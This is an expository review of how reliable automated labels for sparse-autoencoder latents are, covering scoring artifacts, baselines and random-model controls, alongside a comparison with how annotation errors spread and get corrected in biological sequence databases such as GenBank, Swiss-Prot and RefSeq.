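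The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses $n$, which the software calculates from activations that the scorer isn't given. Chen therefore tried rules that don't need $n$. One accepts any passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run, and it reached 0.905. Another accepts a passage if its marks form one unbroken stretch, and it reached 0.924. Chen found both rules by looking at the data, so they might have fitted it by luck, but on 500 new latents the unchanged rules reached 0.902 and 0.913, while the language models reached 0.844.

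The evidence for Gemma is much thinner, with only 27 stored runs on 12 latents of Gemma-2-2B. The rule that is given $n$ reached 0.981, well above the language models' 0.794. Without $n$, counting marks reached 0.837, but the uncertainty was too large to show a real advantage over the language models. The unbroken-stretch rule reached only 0.730. Whether a rule could beat the language models on Gemma without $n$ is therefore unresolved.

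The position of the marks is also a clue. The GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the active ones the latent is most active on the middle token. A rule that accepts a passage if its middle token is marked reaches 0.979, slightly more than counting marks, and it doesn't need $n$. It does so well partly because the software resets its random number generator before choosing marks, so they fall in the same places in every inactive passage and almost never on the middle token. With fresh random positions, the rule would reach 0.880. In simulation, predicting activity only on the middle token gives a correlation of 0.732. The current version of EleutherAI's software, delphi, marks the same position in every inactive passage, and a rule that checks this position reaches 0.978. SAEBench shows its scorer passages without marks, so rules about marks can't work there.

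This doesn't prove that the language models used the clues. When the middle token of an active passage had no mark, gemini-2.0-flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept the passage, which suggests that the position of the marks affected its answers. Llama-3.1-70b showed no clear effect, and neither model seemed to count marks. Chen then rebuilt the tests so that inactive passages had the same patterns of marks as active ones. The rules then scored at chance, but the score of a locally run copy of llama-3.1-70b hardly changed.

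Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data is weak evidence of the label's quality. A latent with a fuzzing score of 0.84 may have a good label, but a rule that ignores the label can score higher on the same passages. The study doesn't show that published rankings of latents or dictionaries are wrong. When a third model scored 49 latents on the stored passages and on new ones without the position clue, the two rankings were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.732.

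This is only weak reassurance about rankings. As a check, Chen planted a position clue in new data. The test for damage to the rankings never gave a positive result, but the planted clue had barely changed the ranking, so the test's sensitivity is still unknown. In a published comparison of two Gemma-2-9B dictionaries, the one with 131k latents scored slightly higher (0.76) than the one with 16k (0.73). Removing the mark clues changed the gap by only 0.004, but the local copy of llama-3.1-70b hadn't reproduced the published order in the first place.

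Chen had to reconstruct the positions of the marks, because Neuronpedia stores only the scorers' answers. There is also no record of which version of the scoring software produced the runs, because the site's 2025 build installed the software from a web address without specifying a version. Chen ran the version that Neuronpedia now specifies on all 2,030 stored runs used in the study, and it reproduced the stored order of the passages every time. That order depends on $n$, so the match is strong evidence that the reconstruction is right. Storing a version number with each run would have made most of this work unnecessary. The site's displayed scores also differ from scores recalculated from the stored answers in 112 of the 1,001 GPT-2 runs.

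### How much scores depend on the settings

A clue present in every run raises all the scores together, but other problems make the scores vary from one run to the next. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. They rescored about 250 latents per experiment while changing one thing at a time: the text collection, the random draw of passages from it, the labelling model, or the wording of the label.

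They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same latent's score when the setting changes. An ICC near 1 means that latents' scores stay about the same relative to each other across settings. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor.

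| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. The random-draw row is the most worrying, because scores from different samples of passages were almost unrelated even though the latent and the text collection stayed the same. The ten latents with the highest simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who picks the best-scoring latents for further study is therefore partly picking at random.

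Score changes between text collections are harder to interpret, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, and differences in content are a less convincing explanation there because both are collections of general text. Fuzzing, the method used in Neuronpedia's stored runs, was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed.

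Average scores were steadier. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. An ICC can also be low because the latents are about equally well labelled, which leaves little lasting difference between them to measure. The results weaken claims about individual latents more than claims about the average latent in a dictionary.

Comparisons between dictionaries are still risky. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw explained 59% of the variance in scores, and the SAE's architecture less than 7%. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection explained 50%. van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the pipeline's settings together outweigh architecture for every test and both models. Their comparison favours this conclusion because it sums four sources of variance against one, but in these two examples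 a single setting outweighed architecture. The study used one layer of each model and one scorer, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

The researchers recommend repeating the scoring on several random draws before interpreting a difference. They also tried comparing the labels' wording, a check that needs less computation, but labels from different runs stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot.

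### Random models and random directions

A label can also fit its latent well when the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of a similar size and trained SAEs on the activations. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, labelled them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. For Pythia-6.9B, the largest model they tested, the scores for the random and trained models overlapped.

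The test still gave scores close to chance when the model's activations had no consistent relation to the text. The researchers showed this in a control experiment, where they kept the trained weights but fed the model fresh random numbers in place of each word. The gap between trained and random models was also wider for the smallest models.

A network with random weights still processes different words differently, so an SAE can find latents for particular words. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. A label such as "the word river" could be accurate and earn a high score whether the model is trained or random, because the score measures how well the label describes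 the latent. Showing that the latent reflects something the model learned requires a separate test.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In the version that came closest to an ordinary SAE, each latent's direction started out random, and training could move it only a limited distance. GPT-4o mini labeled 200 latents from each SAE, then used each label to try to separate 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 that did not. It was right 87% of the time for the restricted SAE and 90% for the ordinary one.

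These directions could be partly learned. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction of length one can therefore have a learned component of length up to 0.6, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. Training could also freely adjust the encoder, which determines when a latent is active. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that label scores are insensitive to large changes in a latent's direction, but not that any random SAE would score well.

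The same team also tested SAEs on artificial data for which they knew all 3,200 true features. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features when some features were much rarer than others. As in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, an SAE could reconstruct well without learning the right features.

### Common faults in labels

Many labels are too broad. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined latent 1943 in a layer 31 dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, which Neuronpedia had labelled as being about coding syntax and web development. A language model wrote a passage to match that label, about putting a button in an HTML page, and the latent did not activate. The researchers' own labelling model produced a much narrower label, about the programming language Dart and the Flutter toolkit, which uses Dart. A passage written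 from that label activated the latent more strongly than any example stored on Neuronpedia.

Labels can also describe the wrong pattern. GPT-5 labelled a latent in Llama-3.1-8B as third-person verbs ending in "-s". This was a reasonable generalisation from the examples, and the error became clear only when a new sentence full of such verbs did not activate the latent. The latent seems to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles.

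He and colleagues picked these two cases to show their method's strengths, but their average scores, which measure how reliably passages written from a label activate the latent, support the same conclusion. On two layers of Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, scored 21% and 28%. Labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40% and 49%, so some of the faults come from using a small labelling model. The researchers' own model, trained first on Neuronpedia's labels and then on activation measurements, scored 46% and 55%. Its training rewards a label for the single strongest activation that its passages produce, which may favour labels that name one powerful trigger over labels that cover everything the latent responds to.

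Broad labels also make different latents look alike. In one Llama dictionary, a latent for page layout in HTML and CSS had the label "Technical terms related to web development and design", and a latent for setting up databases had the label "Technical terms related to databases and software development". Someone searching for software terms would find both but couldn't tell from the labels how specific each latent is.

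A label based on the strongest examples, or on only one kind of text, can miss a second meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations of units in an early language model depended on which text the strongest activations came from. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) added that an explanation can have a high simulation score and still miss what the neuron causes the model to do. Both papers predate the large public dictionaries, so the people who labeled those dictionaries could have known about these risks.

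In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how common different faults are. They built a visual tool, which three interpretability researchers used separately on all 16,384 latents of the Gemma dictionary that contains the Flutter latent. Each spent about two hours judging examples by hand, and software extended those judgements to the rest.

| Category | Meaning | Latents, by researcher |
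|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels fit the examples | 8,403 / 7,567 / 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix | 70 / 1,187 / 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | 731 / 243 / 590 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no clear pattern | 7,123 / 7,369 / 7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 / 18 / 42 |

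On these figures, between 45% and 51% of the latents have good labels. Most of the others are noisy, so a better labelling model may not help, because there may be no short description to find. Checking labels one at a time isn't enough either. For example, latent 13256 responds to "state", and latent 13143 responds to other words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford". The label for latent 13256 is accurate, but only someone who looks at both latents will notice that 13143 doesn't respond to "state".

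The percentages are rough. Each researcher gave a final category to only about 100 latents by hand, and the software's extensions of those judgments agreed poorly with a set of 233 latents that one of the paper's authors had judged more slowly, with help from a language model. The three researchers reached similar totals, which is some reassurance, but they used the same tool and saw the same evidence. The tool also averages over three labels per latent from different models, so the percentages aren't error rates for any single label a Neuronpedia visitor reads.

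Scores alone were a poor substitute for these judgements. When Kim and colleagues sorted the latents by fixed score thresholds, they classed 58% of the noisy latents among the 233 as well explained. The researchers who used the tool identified most of the noisy latents correctly.

### Evidence that labels carry information

Chen tested the labels of 49 GPT-2 latents by swapping them between latents, which would make little difference if the labels were mostly wrong. The test used new 64-token passages, cut at random places so that position didn't help predict the activations. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 when it was given the true labels and 0.013 when it was given labels from other latents. The true label did better for 46 of the 49 latents.

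Most of Jev's success came from picking out the right tokens within a passage, which is harder than recognising the right kind of passage. An open model, Llama-3.1-8B, also did much better with the true labels, at 0.194 compared with 0.019. These labels therefore describe something real about the latents, but they are far from complete, since a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation. Some of the shortfall may come from the scorer rather than the labels.

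Labels can also help answer questions they weren't written to answer. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched three models and collected 4,435 latents that were more active on story-like text. They sorted the latents into three groups by whether each one's activity most closely followed a passage's ratings for characters' agency, sequence of events or world building. They then tried to predict each latent's group from its Neuronpedia label alone.

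A classifier trained on the labels had a macro-F1 score (performance averaged over the three groups, where 1 is perfect) between 0.53 and 0.58, depending on the model. A language model without such training scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and guessing would score 0.33. Some labels matched their groups well, such as "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences" for a Llama latent that followed agency most closely. But three Gemma latents with nearly identical labels about punctuation at the ends of sentences fell into three different groups. Even perfect labels might not separate the groups cleanly, because a vivid story tends to have characters, events and a setting together.

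Labels are thus useful for finding candidates, especially if a researcher reads many of them and looks for a pattern. They are much less reliable when a conclusion depends on the wording of a single label.

### Reporting a score beside a baseline

Chen proposes that every paper report two numbers, the score and the best result that a rule can get on the same passages without the label. The researchers choose a set of such rules $\mathcal{G}$ in advance. A score counts as evidence about a label $e$ only if

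$$\text{score}(e) > \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{score}(g) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(\tilde{e}) \le \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{score}(g)$$

where $\tilde{e}$ is a label taken from another latent. The first condition rules out scores that the construction of the test could explain. The second checks that the scorer loses its advantage when it has the wrong label.

| Test | Measure | Language model or Jev | Best label-free rule |
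|---|---|---|---|
| Stored GPT-2 small runs | Balanced accuracy | 0.838 | 0.979, without being told $n$ |
| Stored Gemma-2-2B runs | Balanced accuracy | 0.794 | 0.981 if told $n$, 0.837 if not |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons | Correlation | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| New GPT-2 small passages | Correlation | 0.331 | 0.015 |

The rule for OpenAI's neurons uses the order of the released file, which lists the five most active passages first. GPT-4, the scorer in that row, was not given this order. Only one of the four tests, the one on new passages, meets the standard.

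The comparison takes little compute because the rules need no language model. It is most useful alongside better-built tests, in which passages start at random places and active and inactive passages have similar marks. Van der Ben and colleagues would also report the name of the text collection, the method of choosing examples, the number of random draws, the labelling model's version and at least one measure of stability. A paper claiming that the language model learned a property needs a further baseline, the score of an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights, because labels for that SAE can be accurate too.

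## How do wrong labels spread into later work?

A wrong label does little harm if people test it before relying on it. If they copy it into another database, use it to choose experiments or train a model on it without testing it first, the error does more harm because it becomes harder to recognise and trace. Biologists have measured this in protein databases, while the evidence on feature labels comes from a few recent papers.

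### Wrong enzyme names in four databases

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues checked what four databases recorded about enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They chose enzymes because an enzyme's function is precisely defined by the reaction it speeds up. Their sample was 7,255 sequences that the databases had assigned to 37 well-studied families. All members of a family carry out the same reaction, and the families belong to six superfamilies, wider groups of related proteins whose reactions differ.

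The team counted a sequence's annotation as wrong if the sequence failed any of four tests. It had to match the known patterns of its superfamily, and then those of its family. It also had to contain the amino acids that the reaction depends on, and score high enough against a statistical model of the family that experts had built by hand.

Swiss-Prot, where experts review every entry, had error rates close to 0% for most families, although a few had much higher rates. The other three databases (TrEMBL, GenBank's NR collection of protein sequences, and the metabolic pathway database KEGG) rely mainly on software. Their average error rates varied widely between superfamilies, as these three examples show.

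| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |

In the worst superfamily, the average error rate was over 60%. For ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the annotations in at least one database were wrong.

The team searched the literature for experiments that contradicted its verdicts and found them for only six of the 1,155 sequences it had judged mislabelled. Laboratories later characterised 27 more sequences, and 26 of the results agreed with the team's method. However, the error rates don't apply to proteins in general, because the team studied enzymes with close relatives that carry out different reactions, and these enzymes are unusually hard to annotate.

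Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the NR sequences by submission year. Almost none of the sequences from 1993 had a wrong annotation, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. Database growth alone can't explain why the share of wrong annotations rose, and annotation methods had improved in those years. The team concluded that copying was probably one of the main causes.

### How copying spreads an error

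In the simplest kind of annotation transfer, software gives a new protein the annotation of the most similar protein that already has one. Copying usually repeats any error in the original, and it can also introduce a new error, because similar proteins may carry out different reactions. About 85% of the errors in NR were overpredictions, annotations more specific than the evidence supported. Often the software had found the right superfamily but then given the protein the name of a specific family within it.

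For example, one sequence in NR was named "mandelate racemase", but it closely resembled a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase, and had the amino acids needed for that enzyme's reaction. Eleven other very similar sequences had the same name. This looks like copying, but NR's records don't show where each annotation came from, so Schnoes and colleagues had to infer it. When they mapped the sequences by similarity and date, they also saw that an isolated early error was often followed by a cluster of similar proteins with the same wrong name.

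A spelling mistake gives more direct evidence of copying. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found the word "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative", in 99 protein records. Sixty-two of these proteins fell into eight families of similar sequences, as one would expect if software had copied the word from protein to protein. Six of the eight families came from a single genome project, so that project's software, rather than later copying, may have produced some of the repeats. In 2022 Goudey and colleagues still found the misspelling in 83 GenBank records and 46 RefSeq records, although many of the earliest affected records no longer had it.

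The misspelling was harmless, but Promponas and colleagues traced a more serious error in the same way. A record from May 2010 described a fungal protein as a fusion of a nuclear pore component and an enzyme called aconitase. The researchers found no evidence that the aconitase part existed and blamed such cases mainly on mistakes in assembling the genome. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four more records described nuclear pore proteins from other fungi as aconitases, though none of these proteins resembled aconitase.

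Expert review reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kunin and Ouzounis found a propagated error in Swiss-Prot itself, in the records for a molecular pump called V-ATPase. The cow, human and worm versions of a small protein named M9.2 were all labeled "subunit H", the name of a different part of the pump. The worm protein is only 96 amino acids long, while real H subunits have more than 400. The cow record cited the paper that introduced the protein as M9.2.

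Repeated copying from one protein to another can also leave an annotation on a protein very different from any that experiments have shown to have that function. Goudey and colleagues took 10.6 million bacterial protein records with an assigned enzyme function and compared each with the most similar protein for which an experiment had confirmed that function. For 19% of the records, the two sequences were less than 35% identical. These annotations may still be right, but they have little experimental support.

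### A simple model of copied errors

A short calculation shows how copying can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose that a share $c$ of new labels are copies of existing ones, and that a share $e$ of the existing labels are wrong. A copy of a wrong label is wrong, and a copy of a right label is wrong with probability $\delta$, because the software sometimes copies it to something that is too different. The remaining labels are made independently, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$. The error rate among new labels is then

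$$e_{\text{new}} = c\,\bigl[e + (1-e)\,\delta\bigr] + (1-c)\,\varepsilon$$

If nobody corrects anything, the error rate of the whole database moves towards the value at which $e_{\text{new}}$ equals $e$:

$$e^{*} = \frac{c\,\delta + (1-c)\,\varepsilon}{1 - c + c\,\delta}$$

With $c = 0.9$ and both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, about 34% of the labels end up wrong, even though each step is right 95% of the time. The share is below 10% with $c = 0.5$ and 84% with $c = 0.99$.

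The error rate increases because copying introduces new errors. If $\delta$ is zero, the long-run error rate is $\varepsilon$, no matter how many labels are copies. The increase is slow. If the database starts with 5% of its labels wrong and every copy comes from a randomly chosen existing label, the error rate reaches about 13% after the database has grown tenfold and 24% after a thousandfold.

The error rate also depends on the length of the copying chain. If software copied only independently made labels, never other copies, the error rate would be about 9% instead of 34%, with the same values of $c$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. This is a good reason to record whether a label is an original or a copy.

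These numbers are illustrative, and 34% is only coincidentally close to the 40% that Schnoes and colleagues found for 2005. The model leaves out correction, which seems to have been rare in NR. When the team rechecked 111 randomly chosen errors, only three had been corrected.

Published models are more detailed than the calculation above, which has only one level except in the case where all copies come from originals. In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005) extend a 2002 probabilistic model of chains of wrong annotations from a simple database to databases with several levels, and work out the quality of each level. Schnoes and colleagues describe the published models as showing that propagation can seriously degrade a database that starts with enough errors. In the calculation above, the starting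 error rate affects how the database reaches its long-run error rate but not the long-run rate itself.

### Choosing latents by their labels

A wrong label can affect later work if researchers use it to decide what to study, even though interpretability papers rarely copy labels from one latent to another. Suppose a researcher searches Neuronpedia for "deception" and steers a model with the ten best matches. If three of the ten actually respond to courtroom vocabulary, their average effect will be partly an effect of legal language, and later papers may cite it as a finding about deception. The search will also miss any latent that tracks deception but is labeled as something else.

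*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (November 2026) suggests that searching for latents by label can miss a lot. The study used 1,600 news summaries that experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers recorded which latents in layer 53 were active while Gemma 3 27B graded the summaries, and selected 140 that were active disproportionately often on either good or bad summaries. They looked at the labels only after selecting the latents.

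Of the 113 labels that Neuronpedia had for these latents, only a few, such as "errors and mistakes" and "writing style, tone, and polish", were clearly relevant to evaluation. Fifty had no evident relation to judging text, 36 were about numbers or quantities, 21 about code or markup, and six about greetings and similar phrases. The researchers also searched the labels for keywords related to the four criteria. Only 13% of the entries matched, including accidental matches such as "code structure delimiters", which matched on "structure".

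The latents themselves were useful. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' coherence ratings from the 74 latents they had selected for that criterion. Its agreement with the experts was 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.50 for Gemma's score. A team that started by searching the labels for "coherence" or "quality" would have missed most of these latents.

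The labels may still have been right. The researchers recorded activations just before the model gave its score, which is a number, so latents for numbers would be expected to be active. A label based on general text can be accurate for that text but of little use for understanding what the latent does in a particular task. It is therefore safer to select latents by their activity on the task, as this study did, and to treat the labels as clues to what those latents might represent.

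### Labels as training data and answer keys

Labels can also become training data for another model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models, which they call explainers, to describe the latents of Llama-3.1-8B. They put a latent's direction into the explainer's input in place of a word, asked what the latent responds to, and trained the explainer to reply with the latent's label from Neuronpedia. The latents came from the wider of Llama Scope's two sets of residual stream dictionaries, which has about 131,000 latents per layer.

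The team also used Neuronpedia's labels in both tests of the explainer. In the main test, GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each explanation matched the label for 1,550 latents kept out of training. The second test used a simulator, a model trained partly on the labels to predict a latent's activations from a description. A systematic fault in the labels could therefore affect the explainer, its main test and, to some extent, its second test, which is less exposed because it compares the simulator's predictions with real activations.

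The team examined 100 explanations that had received a score of zero when GPT-4.1-mini compared them with the labels.

| Reason for the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor Neuronpedia label | 43.5% |
| Explainer's own error | About 27% |
| Latent too rarely active to describe well | 18% |
| Rating model's error | 11% |

One of these latents, in layer 9, is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label is "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer correctly described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", but got a score of zero because its description didn't match the label.

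The team looked only at the explanations that matched their labels worst, so the 43.5% is not an error rate for Neuronpedia's labels. The analysis also couldn't find cases where the explainer had learned to repeat a wrong label, because those explanations would have matched their labels and been scored as correct.

In the test against real activations, the explainer's explanations scored 45.1 out of 100, slightly more than the 43.3 for Neuronpedia's own labels, so it did not simply reproduce the faults in its training data. A model trained on many labels can probably average out errors that vary from label to label, but it learns errors that follow a pattern, such as a habit of describing unclear latents as technical terms. *SAEExplainer*, the labelling model from the previous section, had some protection against such errors because its second stage of training used measured activations.

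In biology, a single wrong database record has misled a trained classifier. The classifier in *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* assigned a protein to the wrong enzyme class with a probability of 1, so a user could not have detected the error from its stated confidence. The researchers traced the mistake to one similar protein with a wrong annotation in Swiss-Prot. When they corrected that annotation, the classifier put the first protein in the right class.

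Any benchmark that uses existing labels as its correct answers will penalise methods that improve on those labels, as Li and colleagues' answer key did. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a method that describes every latent perfectly can score no more than about 90%, while one that reproduces every label, errors included, scores 100%. Researchers comparing labelling methods should therefore prefer tests on new activations, or at least check by hand a sample of the cases where a method disagrees with the answer key.

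As a baseline, Li and colleagues also gave each held-out latent the label of the most similar latent in the training set, which is the closest equivalent to annotation transfer between proteins. These copied labels scored 33.7 in the test against real activations, while the latents' own labels scored 43.3. Copying labels between similar latents therefore loses a good deal of accuracy, and a database that relied on it would have a substantial $\delta$.

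### Shared methods as a source of error

Labelling models write most of Neuronpedia's labels from scratch, so $c$ in the simple model is close to zero, and the error rate stays near $\varepsilon$ however many labels the site adds. There is no evidence so far that feature labels are getting worse over time the way the enzyme annotations did.

Systematic errors by one labelling model are a bigger concern, partly because they mean that two matching labels from that model only weakly confirm each other. Suppose that the model labelled two dictionaries and got 5% of the labels wrong. Two teams then look up labels for matching latents, one in each dictionary. If the errors were independent, both labels would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the model instead always failed on the same 4% of cases and its remaining errors were random, both labels would be wrong in about 4% of cases, or sixteen times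 as often.

Shared methods have caused errors in biology too. Pfam is a library of statistical models that biologists use to recognise protein domains, the units from which proteins are built. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* (Wong, Maurer-Stroh and Eisenhaber, 2010) examined Pfam's 10,340 models and found that more than a thousand included segments that anchor a protein in a membrane or mark it for export from the cell. These segments look alike even in unrelated proteins, because they all have to be water-repellent. A search can therefore report a match when nothing else in the two proteins is similar.

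Wong and colleagues found the problem when a collaborator asked about Alt a 1, a protein from a mould. A Pfam search suggested that it was related to a family of bacterial proteins, but they shared only an export signal. Wong and colleagues estimated that at least 2.1% to 13.6% of the matches to a set of Pfam models in one large protein database were unjustified, depending on how they counted. Such errors can spread without anyone copying them, because every laboratory that runs the same search gets the same false match.

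Feature labels are open to the same kind of error. The Llama labels for the "rather than" latent and for the web design and database latents in the previous section all start with "technical terms", which suggests a stock phrase. Three examples can't show how common this is, but anyone with a copy of the labels could count such phrases and test a sample of the latents they describe. Many groups also score labels with EleutherAI's software or a modified copy of it, so the position clues that Chen found could affect the scores in many papers.

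Copying could become more common if explainers prove useful. Li and colleagues' explainer, trained on only 1,024 labelled latents per layer (less than 1% of the total), reached 71% of its final score against the answer key and 80% of its final score in the test on activations. A team could therefore get careful labels for a small part of a dictionary and have an explainer write the rest. The results might well be better than today's labels, since the careful ones could come from a much better model. The risk of copying wrong labels would grow if someone later trained a second explainer on the first one's output without knowing which labels were original.

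In *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) describe the same situation for proteins, where software often learns from annotations that other software produced. They cite a 2017 count in which only about 7,000 of 214,000 UniProt proteins with an enzyme classification had been classified through experiments. They also say the damage to biology as a whole seems to have been limited. Some errors may cancel out or disappear in the volume of data, and researchers catch others in follow-up experiments, although those experiments take money from new research. Interpretability researchers should find it easier to limit the damage if they run follow-up experiments, because theirs are cheaper.

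Pop and colleagues note that even biologists have hardly studied how errors build up through repeated automatic annotation. No study appears to have measured how widely wrong labels have spread through interpretability papers. One could start with latents whose labels are known to be wrong, such as the Flutter latent in Gemma-2-9B, find the papers that used them and check whether any conclusion depended on the label. This would work only for papers that give each latent's dictionary and index and quote the label as it was at the time, because Neuronpedia may have replaced it since.

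## How are errors found and corrected?

After someone finds a wrong label, a person with permission to change the record has to correct it, and people who relied on the old version need to hear about the change. Biological databases differ in who has that permission, and researchers have partly measured the results.

### Who may change a GenBank record

GenBank lets only the submitter change a record. This is a problem for fungal researchers because fungi are hard to identify and many fungal sequences have the wrong species name. In March 2008, Bidartondo and 255 co-authors pointed out in a letter to *Science*, *Preserving Accuracy in GenBank*, that submitters eventually leave the field and nobody can then correct their records. Outsiders could file a re-annotated copy in a separate section, but the original stayed unchanged, with no flag or link to the copy. The letter proposed that GenBank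 adopt the system museums use for specimens. When a botanist decides that an old specimen has the wrong name, the museum keeps the original name, adds the new opinion beside it and files the specimen under the new name.

NCBI, which runs GenBank, refused. Its director, David Lipman, said that changing people's records wholesale "goes against our idea of an archive" and would cause chaos, according to a news report quoted in the mailing-list thread *Proposal to 'Wikify' GenBank Meets Stiff Resistance* (Cowell, 2008). Lee adds, in *Centralization, Fragmentation, and Replication in the Genomic Data Commons*, that NCBI regarded records as belonging to their contributors, and that this sense of ownership may encourage researchers to submit data. Some people also feared that outside edits would gradually erase the original entries. Even supporters of community editing accepted, in EcoliWiki's *Letter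 to Science about wikifying genome information*, that opening up GenBank "could be quite disruptive", and suggested links from GenBank to outside wikis instead.

The letter asked GenBank to keep the original names, so the fear of erasure doesn't really answer it. But filing sequences under a name chosen by an outsider would have changed search results, and submitters would have lost some control. The mycologists were right about the practical problem, since Lee reports that submitters seldom revise their records and that researchers rarely use the separate section for outside annotations, presumably because they have little incentive to.

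One of GenBank's partners, the European Nucleotide Archive, later gave the mycologists part of what they wanted. Any registered user who supplies evidence can add a correcting note, which the archive's website shows beside the unchanged record, according to its *Clearinghouse for ENA Users*. A Norwegian university has added more than 27 million of these notes to coronavirus records. UNITE, a database of fungal sequences, added over 4,000 in 2023, according to *The UNITE database for molecular identification and taxonomic communication of fungi*. But the notes don't reach GenBank, the Japanese archive or the data portals that draw on the European one, so most people who use an affected sequence may never see them.

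UNITE gives outsiders more power over its own copies of the sequences. Trusted users can rename a sequence in their web browser, and the database keeps the original name and every later change (*The UNITE database for molecular identification of fungi*). Corrections take a lot of expert time. At a two-day workshop in Aberdeen in 2017, participants made 19,508 changes, about 27% of them to names and reference sequences. Several participants still couldn't finish the groups they knew best, some of which contained hundreds of species (*Taxonomic annotation of public fungal ITS sequences from the built environment*).

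NCBI now overrides submitters in one area, the species names of bacteria and similar organisms. Microbiologists permanently attach each species name to a living culture, called the type strain. *Collection and curation of prokaryotic genome assemblies from type strains at NCBI* (Kannan, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains how NCBI compares other genomes with those of type strains. Two genomes usually count as the same species if their matching parts are more than 96% identical. NCBI has checked over 1.1 million genomes this way. It reclassified more than 7,000 new submissions before accepting them, and more than 1,800 genomes already in GenBank.

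NCBI could do this because the type strain is a shared standard, so curators don't have to set their opinion against the submitter's. A type-strain genome can be contaminated or misnamed, which could lead to many other wrong names, so curators review suspicious ones by hand. Latent labels have a similar standard available, since anyone can test a label against the latent's activations on new text, but dictionaries don't.

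### What curators achieve, and what they leave out

RefSeq's staff can act without a submitter's permission, which is useful when a genome is contaminated with DNA from another organism, such as a parasite's DNA in a bird's genome. In *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX*, Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues (2023) screened 1.6 million GenBank genomes and found 36.8 billion contaminated bases, 0.16% of the total. Half of these were in 161 genomes, but NCBI couldn't remove them without the submitters' agreement.

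In RefSeq, the team replaced or dropped contaminated genomes, or worked with submitters to correct them. It removed 548 million contaminated bases from 124 eukaryotic genomes. The contamination the software could detect fell to 0.01% of RefSeq's bases. RefSeq accepts only genomes that pass certain tests, so it was probably cleaner than GenBank to begin with, and the right to make corrections probably explains only part of the difference.

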